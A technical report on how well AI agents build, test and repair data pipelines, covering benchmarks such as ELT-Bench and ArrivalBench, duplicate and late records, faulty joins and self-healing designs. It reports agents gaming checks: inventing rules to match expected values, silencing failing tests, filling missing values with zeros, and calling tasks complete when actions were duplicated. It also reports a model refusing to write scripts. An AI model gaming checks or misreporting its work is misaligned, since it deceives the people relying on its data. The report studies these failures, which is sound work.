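Other companies used the old system's output more directly. Before moving its queries from the database system Hive to Spark, Uber ran them on Spark in the background and compared the results with those of the live jobs. It switched a workflow only after it passed this test. Uber's account involves no language model, which shows that the method doesn't depend on who or what wrote the new code. The consultancy ELCA used the same method on model-written code when it migrated about a thousand stored database procedures, testing every change against the old output.

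At Atlassian, engineers reviewed and corrected a specification before agents wrote any migration code. Afterwards, they relied mainly on comparing the old and new systems' responses instead of reading the code line by line. People still decided what the new system should do, but the comparison replaced part of their work in checking that it did so.

A new table has no old output to compare against, so its checks cover less. *From prompt to PR* (2026), a conference session from dbt Labs, the company behind dbt, describes how the ride-hailing company Careem uses an agent to write new tables. The code must compile, pass data tests and run in the scheduling system, and its links to other tables must be intact. Failures go back to the agent, and engineers see a change only after all four checks pass. Careem's engineers previously reviewed unchecked code and had to work out in their heads what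 each query would do. The checks remove much of that work, but they can't determine how a business measure should be defined, such as whether revenue should include returns.

### How well agents build pipelines now

In July 2026, Meng and colleagues tested 16 models on the 100 data-engineering tasks in the *DataClawEval* benchmark, using five data-processing systems. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 74.9 out of 100, and the weakest model scored 60.3. In most tasks, 70% of the score was for the output and 30% for how the agent worked, so a score of 74.9 does not mean that the agent solved three-quarters of the tasks.

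Results varied more between data systems than between models. Every model scored above 74 on MySQL, while none scored above 69.8 on HiveSQL. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked sixth overall but did best on FlinkSQL, which processes continuous streams of data. It scored 85.0 there, compared with 69.0 for GPT-5.5. A company choosing an agent should therefore look at results for the system it uses.

The same agent could also do well on one attempt and badly on the next. Meng and colleagues ran four of the models three times on each task. The average gap between a model's best and worst scores ranged from 12.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 26.8 points for Hy3. Hy3 solved 75.5% of tasks at least once, but only 49.0% in all three runs.

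This instability affects writing and repairing a pipeline more than its nightly runs, which normally reuse the same code. It can even help when there is an independent answer to check against. If the shop has last year's revenue figures, it can ask the agent for three versions of the pipeline and keep one whose output matches. Without those figures, it may have three different tables and no way to choose between them.

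Newer models have come out since, so the score of 74.9 probably understates what agents can do today. An earlier benchmark shows that such scores can go out of date quickly, sometimes for reasons other than the model.

### When the answer key is wrong

*ELT-Bench* asks agents to build 100 complete pipelines that produce 203 finished tables. In its original evaluation, an agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 loaded the source data correctly in 37% of tasks but got only 1% of the tables right. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) kept the same control program but replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent then loaded the data correctly in 96% of tasks and got 22.7% of the tables right. The improvement is smaller when compared with the best agent in the original study, for which García-Carrasco and colleagues cite 11.3%.

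Zanoli and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was lowering the score. For each of the 660 columns that the grader had marked wrong, they had Claude Opus 4.5 search for a query that would reproduce the expected values. A data engineer then reviewed every report and assigned each mismatch to a cause.

The agent was at fault in 442 columns. In 156 others, its answer was right but the grader rejected it because of the format. For example, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441 and the answer key had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, such as "the 2010 season" for a football season that spans two calendar years. The last 30 had expected values that no reasonable query could produce.

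The researchers could not replace those 30 answers because engineers disagreed on what the correct ones were. Three engineers independently wrote queries for the columns, and any two agreed on only 57.8% of them on average. For six columns, all three got different results. The researchers removed the 30 columns and corrected how the grader treated formats, but they kept the ambiguous descriptions because agents also face unclear requests in real work. With the same agent and model, the number of correct tables rose from 46 to 66 (32.5%) out of 203.

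The audit covered only columns that had failed, so it was much more likely to raise the score than to lower it. It would have missed any wrong answer from the agent that matched a wrong answer key. Most of the mismatches were real mistakes in code that had run and produced a table. They included 221 columns with faulty logic and 157 with the wrong type of join, which can drop rows or add spurious ones.

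An old production system can be wrong in the same ways as a benchmark's answer key. Reconciliation can show that the shop's old and new tables differ on 10 March, but someone who knows how the shop closes its books has to decide which is right. An agent told to match the old table might copy an old bug into the new system.

An agent might also invent a rule to make its output match the expected values. One *ELT-Bench* column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. Its expected values fit only if "most influential" meant a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked 306th on the site, while users with scores above 87,000 did not count. An agent that keeps revising its code until the output matches could write that rule into a production pipeline and pass its own check.

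## Why can a pipeline pass its checks once and be wrong on the next run?

Most of the checks described so far examine a single run on data that is complete before the run begins. The shop's nightly revenue job instead adds new records to a table that earlier runs wrote. Code that handles one complete batch correctly can still give wrong results when an order arrives two days late or twice.

### How records arrive

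Duplicates are a normal result of sending messages over a network. If the order system sends a record and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the record or only the acknowledgement went missing. It must risk either sending a duplicate or leaving a gap. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, a guide to a widely used system for passing records between programs, describes a setting called "at least once" delivery, in which a failure never loses a message but may cause it to arrive more than once.

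A pipeline that passed its checks on one run can be wrong on the next if messages arrive twice or out of order, and the payments company Stripe warns its customers to expect both. Stripe sends a shop's server a message for each event, such as a payment, and if delivery fails, it keeps trying for up to three days. It doesn't guarantee the order, so the message about paying an invoice may arrive before the one about creating it. Stripe suggests that shops log the ID of every event they process and skip repeats, but this can miss some duplicates because Stripe sometimes generates two separate events for the same occurrence.

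For the revenue job, irregular deliveries could cause these errors:

| Delivery | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Late | An order from 3 March arrives on 5 March | Revenue for 3 March stays too low |
| Twice | The order system resends an order | The order counts twice |
| Out of order | The return of order 1002 arrives before the sale | The sale overwrites the return and counts as revenue |
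| Again after a crash | The job adds half a batch to the total, crashes and starts over | That half counts twice |
| Backfill, a reload of past data | An engineer reloads February to add missing orders | The orders already in the table count twice |

Removing duplicates also requires a rule for what makes a record unique. According to Databricks' *Processing guarantees in Lakeflow pipelines*, if a source sends a record twice, the software writes both copies to the table unless the user adds a step to remove one. The guide warns against choosing the identifying columns based on what looks distinct in sample data. If an agent identified orders by customer, date and amount, the pipeline would drop a genuine second order from someone who bought the same thing twice in a day, and a small sample might contain no such customer.

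### Idempotence and a stricter rule

An incremental job is idempotent only if receiving the same order again leaves the final table unchanged. According to dbt's *Configure incremental models*, such a job usually appends every row it reads unless the engineer defines a unique key, so the repeated order becomes a second row. If the order number is the key, the job replaces the old row instead.

An idempotent job can still miss late records. dbt's example of one reads only records at least as recent as the newest one in the finished table. Once the table contains an order from 4 March, the job skips any order from 3 March that arrives afterwards. Running the job again gives the same table, still without the late order. dbt's *Incremental patterns for near real-time data* shows a partial remedy, in which each hourly run also reprocesses the hour before. That would still miss a message that Stripe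 delivers on its third day of trying.

Pranay Kothari's *ArrivalBench* therefore tests pipelines against a stricter rule:

final table (pipeline, delivery schedule) = table computed in one go from the complete log

The equation must hold for every delivery schedule. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the schedule, so the same records must produce the same table whether they arrive together, late or twice. If the tables differ, the pipeline mishandles at least one kind of delivery.

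The rule also provides an oracle, since a separate program can compute the right-hand side. The shop could rebuild the revenue table from every order ever placed and compare it with the table the nightly runs produced. The comparison can't show whether revenue should include returns, because both calculations would have to use the same definition of revenue.

### Passing once and failing on replay

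Kothari examined nine earlier benchmarks and found seven in which agents build something that would run repeatedly in real use. All seven, including *ELT-Bench*, grade the work with a snapshot test, which runs it once on fixed data. *ArrivalBench* adds replay tests, which run the same pipeline again with its records delivered differently.

In each of the 40 tasks, an agent writes a SQL script for the database DuckDB. The instructions say that the script will run once per batch, that its tables will persist between runs, and that it must store any history it needs. They don't mention late or repeated records. The agent gets up to three attempts, stopping when a script passes. The benchmark runs each script once on the complete log and, if it fails, returns either an error message or examples of wrong rows. Eleven models from eight organisations did each task five times, for 200 trials per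 model.

The benchmark then replayed every finished script under two harmless schedules and four or five difficult ones. In the table below, "silently wrong" is the share of pipelines that produced a wrong output table in at least one difficult replay, counting only those that passed the snapshot test and never crashed during a replay. The last two columns show how often pipelines produced the right output table in the tests on which each model did worst. The ordering tests cover late and out-of-order records, and the repetition tests cover duplicates, crashes and backfills.

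| Model | Passed snapshot test | Silently wrong on replay | Right in hardest ordering test | Right in hardest repetition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 98.7% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% | 96.3% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 98.9% | 51.8% |
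| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 85.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% | 96.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 34.3% | 33.4% |

The snapshot test barely distinguishes ten of these models, although their silent failure rates range from 7.0% to 73.7%. The replay results do not support a full ranking either. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are clearly better than Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, but the difference between the two leaders is within the margin of error, as are the differences among the six models from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Gemma.

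The failures recurred when Kothari repeated the whole experiment. No model's rate moved by more than 5.9 points, and mostly the same tasks failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's 14 wrong pipelines, for example, all came from five tasks, and all five failed again.

Repairing the script until it passed the snapshot test helped very little with replay, because the feedback contained no information about repeated deliveries. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the snapshot test on 67.5% of its first attempts and on 100% after repairs, yet 45.3% of its pipelines were silently wrong on replay. The repairs probably did little harm, since when Kothari compared pipelines by the same model for the same task, those that had needed repair failed on replay about as often as those that had passed immediately. An agent that tests the shop's revenue job by running it once over all the orders also gets no information about repeated deliveries.

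Some of the worst results arose because many pipelines were unfit for nightly use even with perfect deliveries. When the records arrived in order and without duplicates but in several batches, only 60.8% of Codestral's pipelines and 68.2% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's produced the correct table. Counting only pipelines that passed both harmless schedules lowers Qwen's silent failure rate from 73.7% to 57.6%, but leaves the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 unchanged.

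An agent could try to find these faults without a replay, by reasoning through what the code would do with a late record. Wang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested this ability in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Event-Time Stream-Processing Semantics?* They gave five models short lists of events and asked which totals a pipeline would output and which late events it would drop. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got everything right in 85% of cases overall and 74% of the hardest ones, which had no more than eight events. The other four stayed below 50%. Newer models are probably better at this, but running the code is still more reliable.

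### Two copies in the same batch

One of the wrong pipelines in *ArrivalBench* contained code to remove duplicates, and it worked in some replays. Adapted to the shop's orders, the code looks like this:

```sql
INSERT INTO order_history
SELECT n.order_number, n.order_date, n.price
FROM new_orders AS n
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM order_history AS h
    WHERE h.order_number = n.order_number
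);
```

The first line adds rows to the history table, a permanent table of all orders so far. The next two lines take those rows from the current batch. The `WHERE NOT EXISTS` condition keeps a row only if the inner query finds no order with the same number in the history table. Another part of the script, not shown here, computes revenue from that table.

*ArrivalBench* gives the results for three records worth 425 in total:

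| Delivery | Rows in history | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each record once | 3 | 425 |
| One record again in a later batch | 3 | 425 |
| One record twice in the same batch | 4 | 675 |

In the second case, the repeated record is already in the history, so the condition excludes it. In the third, the database compares both copies with the history as it was before the insertion began, when it contained neither, so it inserts both. Revenue is 250 (59%) too high, and the database reports no error. A test that each date appears only once in the revenue table would also pass, because the extra money is inside one day's total. A uniqueness test on the history table would catch the duplicate if someone had written one and ran it after every batch.

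Two copies of the same event can easily reach a pipeline in one batch. In *Single webhook event fired 2 times in the span of a few milliseconds*, a thread on the developer forum of the payments company Square, a user posted a log in which the same booking event arrived twice, eight milliseconds apart. Someone replied that this was expected and suggested using the event's ID to skip repeats. Another user objected that a few milliseconds gave their system no time to record the first copy before the second arrived. An hourly or nightly batch would normally contain both copies.

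The pipeline can avoid the error by keeping one row per order number within the batch before it looks at the history. The agent left this step out because it followed an incomplete instruction. In this version of the experiment, Kothari told the models to store each event only if it was not already present, believing that this covered duplicates. With this advice, Haiku 4.5's silent failures fell from 52.2% to none, while its crash rate stayed at about 30%. Sonnet 5 took the advice more literally, and 54.4% of its pipelines failed silently, compared with 48.2% without it. That difference is within the margin of error, but all the failures came from duplicate delivery.

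### What a warning changes

A more general instruction worked better for the strongest models. Kothari added a short paragraph saying that records might arrive late, out of order or twice, that the script might crash and run again, and that someone might backfill old data. The paragraph also required the final table to match one computed from the complete log.

| Model | Silently wrong, before → after | Error, before → after | Any failure, before → after |
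|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 7.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 1.5% | 21.0% → 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% → 10.5% | 9.0% → 37.0% | 51.0% → 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% → 35.1% | 30.5% → 29.5% | 67.5% → 54.5% |

The silent failure rates again leave out pipelines that crashed, so the columns don't add up. Opus 5's errors were refusals to write a script, not crashes.

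GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had no silent failures after the warning. With only 40 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%, but the improvement is large for one paragraph of text. A company could put such a warning in its standing instructions to every agent. The result suggests that these models could already handle repeated records but didn't always do so unless the request mentioned them.

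Sonnet 5's silent failures fell by almost 38 points, but its total failures fell by only seven, because many of its pipelines now crashed. After the warning, the model usually declared a primary key, which makes the database reject a second row with the same identifier. But it often didn't write code to remove the second row first, so when a duplicate arrived, the database rejected it and the run stopped. The replays produced 71 errors of this type, up from 17 without the warning.

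Kothari found the same trade-off among the pipelines that Sonnet 5 wrote after the incomplete advice about storing events. Of the 67 pipelines with some protection against duplicates within a batch, 40.3% crashed on duplicate delivery and none was silently wrong. Of the 133 without that protection, none crashed on duplicate delivery, but 72.2% produced a wrong table.

According to dbt's guide to incremental jobs, a key that appears twice among the new rows may make the run fail, depending on the database and the method of updating the table. An agent that saw its pipeline stop safely on one database shouldn't assume that it would stop on another.

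### When a crash is the better outcome

For the shop's accounts, a crash is usually better than a wrong total. Kothari points out that a wrong total may not be noticed until a quarter later.

A crash prevents a silent error only if the crashed run leaves nothing half-finished. If the job has already added half a batch of orders to a total, restarting it can silently count those orders twice. Databricks avoids this within its own tables by saving each batch's output together with a record of what the job has read, so a failed batch leaves no trace and the job can safely repeat it. This guarantee doesn't cover writes to outside systems, such as another company's database.

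Crashes are also a problem when their cause is routine. If duplicates arrive every week, a pipeline that crashes on them will need an engineer every week, when a few more lines of code could have dropped the extra copies. For some uses, a delay may also do more damage than a small error. A warehouse manager deciding what to reorder today can probably work with a sales count that is 1% too high, but not with an empty table. The primary key is therefore a good safeguard against unexpected duplicates, but the code should handle the expected ones.

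### Human engineers and the limits of the benchmark

To see whether the tasks were unusually hard for models, Kothari asked four practising data engineers to try five of them. The engineers got the same instructions as the models, without the warning, but no feedback from the snapshot test. Of their 19 pipelines, 68.4% passed the test, a lower rate than any model's. On replay, 57.1% of the pipelines that passed and didn't crash were silently wrong, compared with 0% to 68% for the models on the same five tasks.

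The engineers made different mistakes from the models. They passed three of seven tests each for late and out-of-order records, but six of nine each for duplicates and crashes, and five of nine for backfills. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because one more pass each for late and out-of-order records would have put both above the backfill result. The engineers were also unpaid and worked on their own machines, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. All four declared a primary key on at least one task without being asked, which turned some of their errors into crashes.

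Kothari alone wrote or oversaw all the tasks, and they use only one database, DuckDB. Its version of SQL may make it easier to sort records by time than to handle repeats, which could explain why the models did worse on repetition. The reference solutions all remove duplicates in much the same way. Some companies deliberately ignore records that arrive after a deadline, such as after closing the month's books. *ArrivalBench* counts that as a failure because its rule requires every record to end up in the table.

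The schedules deliberately include difficult deliveries, so the percentages also don't measure the share of nights on which a pipeline would be wrong. A pipeline that mishandles duplicates may be right every night until a duplicate arrives. The results do show that a snapshot test gives no warning of this fault. The replays take about 1.2 seconds of computing per pipeline, which makes them practical as an acceptance test.

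### Newer models and longer outages

No *ArrivalBench* results appear to have been published for newer models such as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. The closest evidence is *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which tested whether agents instructed to do everything exactly once repeat their own actions, such as charging a customer or sending an email, when a network fault occurs.

When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a single request twice, no error appeared, so the agents had no reason to check. The duplication rate was then 74%, with almost no difference between models. The agents reported the task as completed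 in 90% of all cases with a duplicate.

These figures are a poor guide to how well the same models write pipelines. GPT-5.6 Sol was in both studies. It had a 74% duplicate rate when the network delivered a request twice, but only 7.0% of its pipelines in *ArrivalBench* were silently wrong. The difference makes sense because a pipeline can compare the identifiers of incoming records, while many of Li's services offered no way to recognise a repeated request. In a variant where every service accepted an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat, agents attached one in 98% of cases and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Newer models will probably do at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on *ArrivalBench*, especially with a warning.

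A pipeline that passes every replay can still fail if a delay is longer than those tested. Payment providers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. If a job charges a customer, crashes, and repeats the charge after the provider has deleted the key, the customer pays twice. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied this problem in 630 artificial payment pipelines, most with a planted defect. Simulating a five-minute outage would find 15% of the timing defects that Sharma's checker found, and finding all of them would take a simulated 12-hour outage. The percentages depend on Sharma's chosen settings and may differ for real payment systems.

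Whether a key lasts long enough depends on how old a charge can be when the job processes it again. Sharma calculates this age by adding the time since the job last saved its progress, the length of the outage, the restart, the time needed to clear the backlog, and any delay in the source data. In one example, the job saves its progress every minute, the outage lasts 45 minutes, and clearing the backlog takes about as long again. The total is 1.54 hours, and the provider keeps the key for 24 hours. With the same settings, an outage of about 12 hours would push the total past 24 hours, but a test that kept the job down for one hour would not reveal the problem.

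## What happens when the agent misunderstands the data or repairs only the symptom?

A replay test can't reveal that an agent misunderstood the data, because the reference table uses the same definitions. The agent might filter on the wrong status, match customers by name instead of number, or assign revenue to the day an order shipped, and still produce a plausible total.

### One order, two payments

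Suppose the accountants want revenue to include only orders that customers have paid for. An earlier step has already added up the items in each order, and the payments are in a separate table. An agent might write this query:

```sql
SELECT o.order_date, SUM(o.order_total) AS revenue
FROM orders AS o
JOIN payments AS p
  ON p.order_number = o.order_number
WHERE o.status = 'completed'
GROUP BY o.order_date;
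```

The join leaves out orders without a payment, as the accountants asked. But the customer who placed order 1001 paid 20 by gift card and 40 by bank card, so the joined rows look like this:

| Order | Date | Order total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 3 March | 60 | 20 |
| 1001 | 3 March | 60 | 40 |
| 1003 | 4 March | 50 | 50 |

The query sums the order totals and reports revenue of 120 for 3 March instead of 60, which makes the two-day total 170 instead of 110.

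The usual data tests all pass. Order numbers are still unique in the orders table, because the extra row exists only while the query runs. The finished table has one row per date, no missing values, and a valid number in every revenue field. If every order in the test data had only one payment, the totals would also be right.

Adding up the order totals before and after the join would expose the error, since joining to payments should never increase the sum. But an agent that notices the increase could still fix it badly by changing the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT o.order_total)`, which adds each different amount only once. That gives the correct 60 for 3 March, but on a day with two separate orders of 60, it gives 60 instead of 120. A sound fix keeps one row for each order that has at least one payment.

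Mistakes like this make up a large share of the errors that remain once a model knows the schema. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the live schema of an Oracle database. With this method, the number of queries that failed to run fell to 13, but another 174 ran and returned the wrong result. By the study's estimate, 60–70% of those had a missing grouping column or the wrong grain, 15–20% had a faulty join, and 15–20% had a wrong or missing filter. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark of questions that span several databases, 90% of failures came from a wrong plan or wrong code, and few came from choosing the wrong data.

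Benchmarks can hide duplicated rows too. BIRD, a widely used set of database questions with reference queries, ignores repeated rows when it grades a result. When Zhou and Lin (2026) counted them in *ModularSQL*, the scores of three open models fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points. Their remedy flags a result at runtime if at least 80% of its rows are redundant copies. It would not flag the shop's revenue table, because grouping by date has already merged the copies into one inflated figure.

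### Auditing the query instead of the result

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes checking whether the computation that ran matches the request and the agent's explanation. Before writing a query, the agent fills in an "execution contract", a structured record of the tables, join keys, filters, grouping and formula it plans to use. A program can then check that the query contains each of these and that the reported answer follows from the query's result.

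The paper tests this kind of audit on 100 questions from a small version of BIRD, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The model answered each question under three prompts. One asked for only a query, one for a plain-language summary and then a query, and one for a contract and then a query. A validator then compared the joins, filters, grouping and other operations in each query with those in the benchmark's correct query. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

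| Prompt | Correct answers | Queries that passed the audit | Correct answer, failed audit | Wrong answer, passed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 39 | 11 | 30 |
| Summary first | 22 | 43 | 13 | 34 |
| Contract first | 24 | 40 | 11 | 27 |

Depending on the prompt, 46% to 59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed the audit. A wrong query can give the right answer by luck. For example, a query that ignores returns can still give the right answer on a day with no returns. The samples are too small to tell which prompt is best, and the 95% confidence interval for the query-only prompt runs from 32% to 77%.

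However, the audit was a poor guide to which answers were right. Across the three prompts, 249 queries ran. Of those that passed the audit, 25% gave the correct answer, compared with 28% of those that failed. Part of the problem is that the validator rejects a valid query if it can't establish that the query is equivalent to the reference. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible readings of the question. The experiment is good evidence that a correct number can come from a faulty query, but it gives a company little reason to let this validator decide what reaches production.

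The summaries had a different weakness. Under that prompt, 83 queries ran, but the final answer agreed with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. In at least 16 cases, a reviewer who relied on the summary could have accepted something different from what the agent had computed.

An audit in production would also be weaker than the one in the experiment, where the validator had a correct query for comparison. A company that asks for a new table has only the agent's contract. The shop's faulty revenue query would match a contract that specified only the right tables, join key and filter. The audit would catch the error only if the contract also stated that the joined table should have one row per order.

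The paper recommends that agents normally commit to a contract before they see any data values, so that they can't adjust the plan to fit a result. The experiment didn't test this rule, and a data-engineering agent will often have to break it. For example, the agent can hardly learn that "R" means "returned" without looking at some rows.

### How a pipeline repairs itself

A misunderstanding can also enter a pipeline that used to be correct, when an agent repairs it. In a self-healing pipeline, software detects a failure, diagnoses it, patches the code or the data, reruns the job and closes the alert. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, set out an open-source design for this and describe how it would handle a renamed column:

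1. A schema check fails because another team has renamed `customer_id` to `cust_id`.
2. An agent looks up what depends on the column and finds 14 downstream models and two dashboards.
3. Another agent compares the new schema with the one from the last successful run, identifies the rename, and finds a similar incident from four months earlier.
4. A planning agent picks a repair from an approved list and proposes a code change that maps the new name to the old one.
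5. An engineer approves the change, and the system reloads the affected data.
6. A verification agent reruns the checks that failed and confirms that the downstream tables are up to date.
7. The system closes the incident and stores it as a precedent for later diagnoses.

Diagnosis is harder when nothing crashes. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in working data systems and asked agents to find the cause. In one case, a dashboard showed daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The exchange-rate table was supplying the previous day's rates, and the error passed through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard. The researchers also added a misleading ticket that blamed the dashboard's query. An agent that believed the ticket would edit the dashboard without correcting the outdated rates.

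Seven proprietary models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average. In about 18% of those correct diagnoses, they had looked at less than half of the expected evidence. In the exchange-rate case, for example, an agent could read only the dashboard figure and the build log and still guess correctly. The benchmark accepts only one trail of evidence per fault, so some of these diagnoses may have had support that the scoring didn't count. Agents would probably do better on a renamed column, where the error message contains the missing name. For silent faults, though, an agent that patched whatever it first blamed would change the wrong thing about half the time.

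### Repairs that only stop the alarm

Step 6 tests whether the original symptom has gone, and a bad repair can pass that test as easily as a good one. For example:

| Failure | Repair that makes the checks pass | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| The order system renames its date column | The agent maps the old name to the shipping date, which has the same type | Revenue moves to a later day, and sometimes to the next month |
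| Some prices arrive empty | The agent fills them with 0 | Revenue is too low, and nobody can tell afterwards which prices were missing |
| Some payment numbers appear twice | The agent turns the failed uniqueness test into a warning | Duplicate payments reach the reports without stopping the run |

If the price of 20 in order 1001 goes missing, the second repair gives revenue of 40 for 3 March instead of 60. Filling the gap with an average price might bring the monthly total closer to the correct figure, but would also make the invented price harder to spot.

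Better checks exist for some of these repairs. Renaming a column doesn't change its contents, so for orders the shop has already loaded, the new column should contain the same dates as the old one. The shipping date would fail this comparison on any order that shipped a day or more after the customer placed it. For missing or conflicting values, the pipeline can set the record aside. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a system that does this when loading scientific tables. When two labels conflicted, it kept the first and quarantined the second with a reason, so a person could still see the conflict. The system and a general coding agent cost about the same per run, and the coding agent didn't invent values in those tests either.

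No study appears to have measured how often agents make bad repairs of this type in data pipelines. The nearest evidence comes from software security. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive code. In 170 of them (16.5%), the code passed its functional tests but still contained a vulnerability. In one case, an agent had to stop a program from running commands hidden in a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the tests passed because they used only harmless input. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. The same failure can still happen in a data pipeline, because its tests can also leave out the input that caused the problem.

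Eshun and colleagues took no measurements, so they can't say how often their design would make this mistake. They call the paper "prescriptive, not empirical", and their cost figures are estimates. Their example policy lets the system retry a failed task without approval up to five times a day per pipeline. Reloading part of a table needs one person's approval, and people must make schema changes themselves. People also take over when no approved repair fits or when verification fails.

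The engineer who approves the column mapping in step 5 is therefore the main protection against choosing the wrong date. Eshun and colleagues warn that engineers may start approving mappings without checking them if the agent is usually right. They also want the system to record whether a person or only an automatic check confirmed each repair, since a pipeline can recover by coincidence. Otherwise, the agent could base its next repair on a wrong mapping that passed the checks.

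Other designs put the human decision at a different point. Databricks' Genie ZeroOps tries fixes on cloned data before a user approves them. In the Bauplan example in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), an engineer writes the acceptance test for the repair. The engineer's test is harder to pass by merely stopping the alarm, provided it covers more than the original symptom.

### Making the wrong join impossible to write

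*Pipeline Denotational Design* tries to prevent some errors of meaning before any data arrives. Each table has a declared grain, and each operation has a rule for how it changes the grain. For a join, the rule is:

grain of the result = grain of table 1 ∪ (grain of table 2 − join key)

In the shop's query, the orders table has the grain {order}, the payments table has the grain {order, payment}, and the join key is the order number. The result has the grain {order, payment}, or one row per payment within each order. A program can work this out from the declarations alone, even if no order in the test data has two payments.

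Checking only the finished table would not be enough, because grouping by date gives one row per day whether or not the join duplicated anything. The method prevents duplication mainly through its join operations. Its default join requires each row of the main table to match at most one row of the other, so it rejects joining orders to payments. The agent could instead use an operation that keeps only orders with a matching payment and adds no rows, which is what the accountants wanted. An agent that needs one row per payment must explicitly choose a different join. If it chose that join by mistake and then summed the order totals, revenue could still come out too high.

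The method also depends on somebody describing the source correctly. In one of the paper's examples, an order system sends a full list of an order's items in every file. If a customer removes an item, it stops appearing in the files. A pipeline that keeps the latest record of each item will never delete the removed one, so the shop would go on counting its price as revenue. If the declarations treat each file as a new version of the whole order, the pipeline has to use the latest complete list, which leaves out the removed item. But if they describe the records as separate events, the faulty pipeline also passes the type check.

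Experienced engineers had made this mistake in real work, and had also written a lookup that used outdated customer records. Claude Opus 4.8 made both mistakes when it received the same written requirements and schemas without a typed design. Two examples can't show how often newer models would make such mistakes, and the paper doesn't yet report how many errors its method prevents. Its planned evaluation will compare pipelines built with and without the method.

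The strength of the guarantee also varies. One version of the method uses proofs that a computer can check. The version in production uses a tool built on Claude to produce a document of evidence for a person to review, so a model's misreading could still get through. Even a complete proof would show only that the pipeline meets its specification, not that the specification defines revenue correctly.

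### When a tool answers a different question

An agent can understand the request and still load the wrong data because a tool ignored part of its query. Suppose the shop had 1,000 orders in March, and an agent queries the order system for how many of them customers sent back. The agent uses the name for the status filter given in the system's documentation, but that name is wrong. The system ignores the unknown filter, counts every March order, and outputs 1,000 with a success code.

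SilentGuard, the system that *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* introduces, tests such replies with two more queries. It asks for the number of March orders that customers did not return and for the number of all March orders. The counts should satisfy this equation:

returned + not returned = all orders

With a working filter, the two counts might be 80 and 920, which add up to the total of 1,000. Here the system ignores the filter both times, so SilentGuard gets 1,000 for each count, and their sum is 2,000 instead of 1,000. It repeats the check once and, if the numbers still don't add up, withholds the count from the agent.

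In tests with deliberately faulty services, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without protection and in 1.7% with SilentGuard. For three versions of GPT-5.6, the rate fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. The protection depended on withholding the suspect count. When the open models saw the count with a warning, they still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs, and 40% of those answers mentioned the warning. This suggests that a failed check in a pipeline should stop the load, because an agent that gets only a warning may carry on.

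SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. In the runs with a fault, the open models' share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other answers were that the count could not be determined. The shop would get a late report instead of a wrong one, and someone would still have to fix the query.

Another version of SilentGuard repaired the count by calculating it a different way. On the faults it was designed for, it often recovered the right number. On 216 tests with new types of fault, it gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. Standard SilentGuard gave 41 correct answers and 53 wrong ones on the same tests, and gave no answer on the other 122. Automatic repair produced more correct numbers, but a user could not tell which of its "verified" numbers to trust.

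Of the 15 public research services that the paper examined, 11 had at least one silent fault, and one count was 691 times too high. On nine real services with one wrongly documented filter, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A simpler check, which rejects any filter name missing from the service's official list, reduced them to 21.0%. This check takes few enough resources to be practical for most pipelines, although it can't detect a misspelled value such as "retruned".

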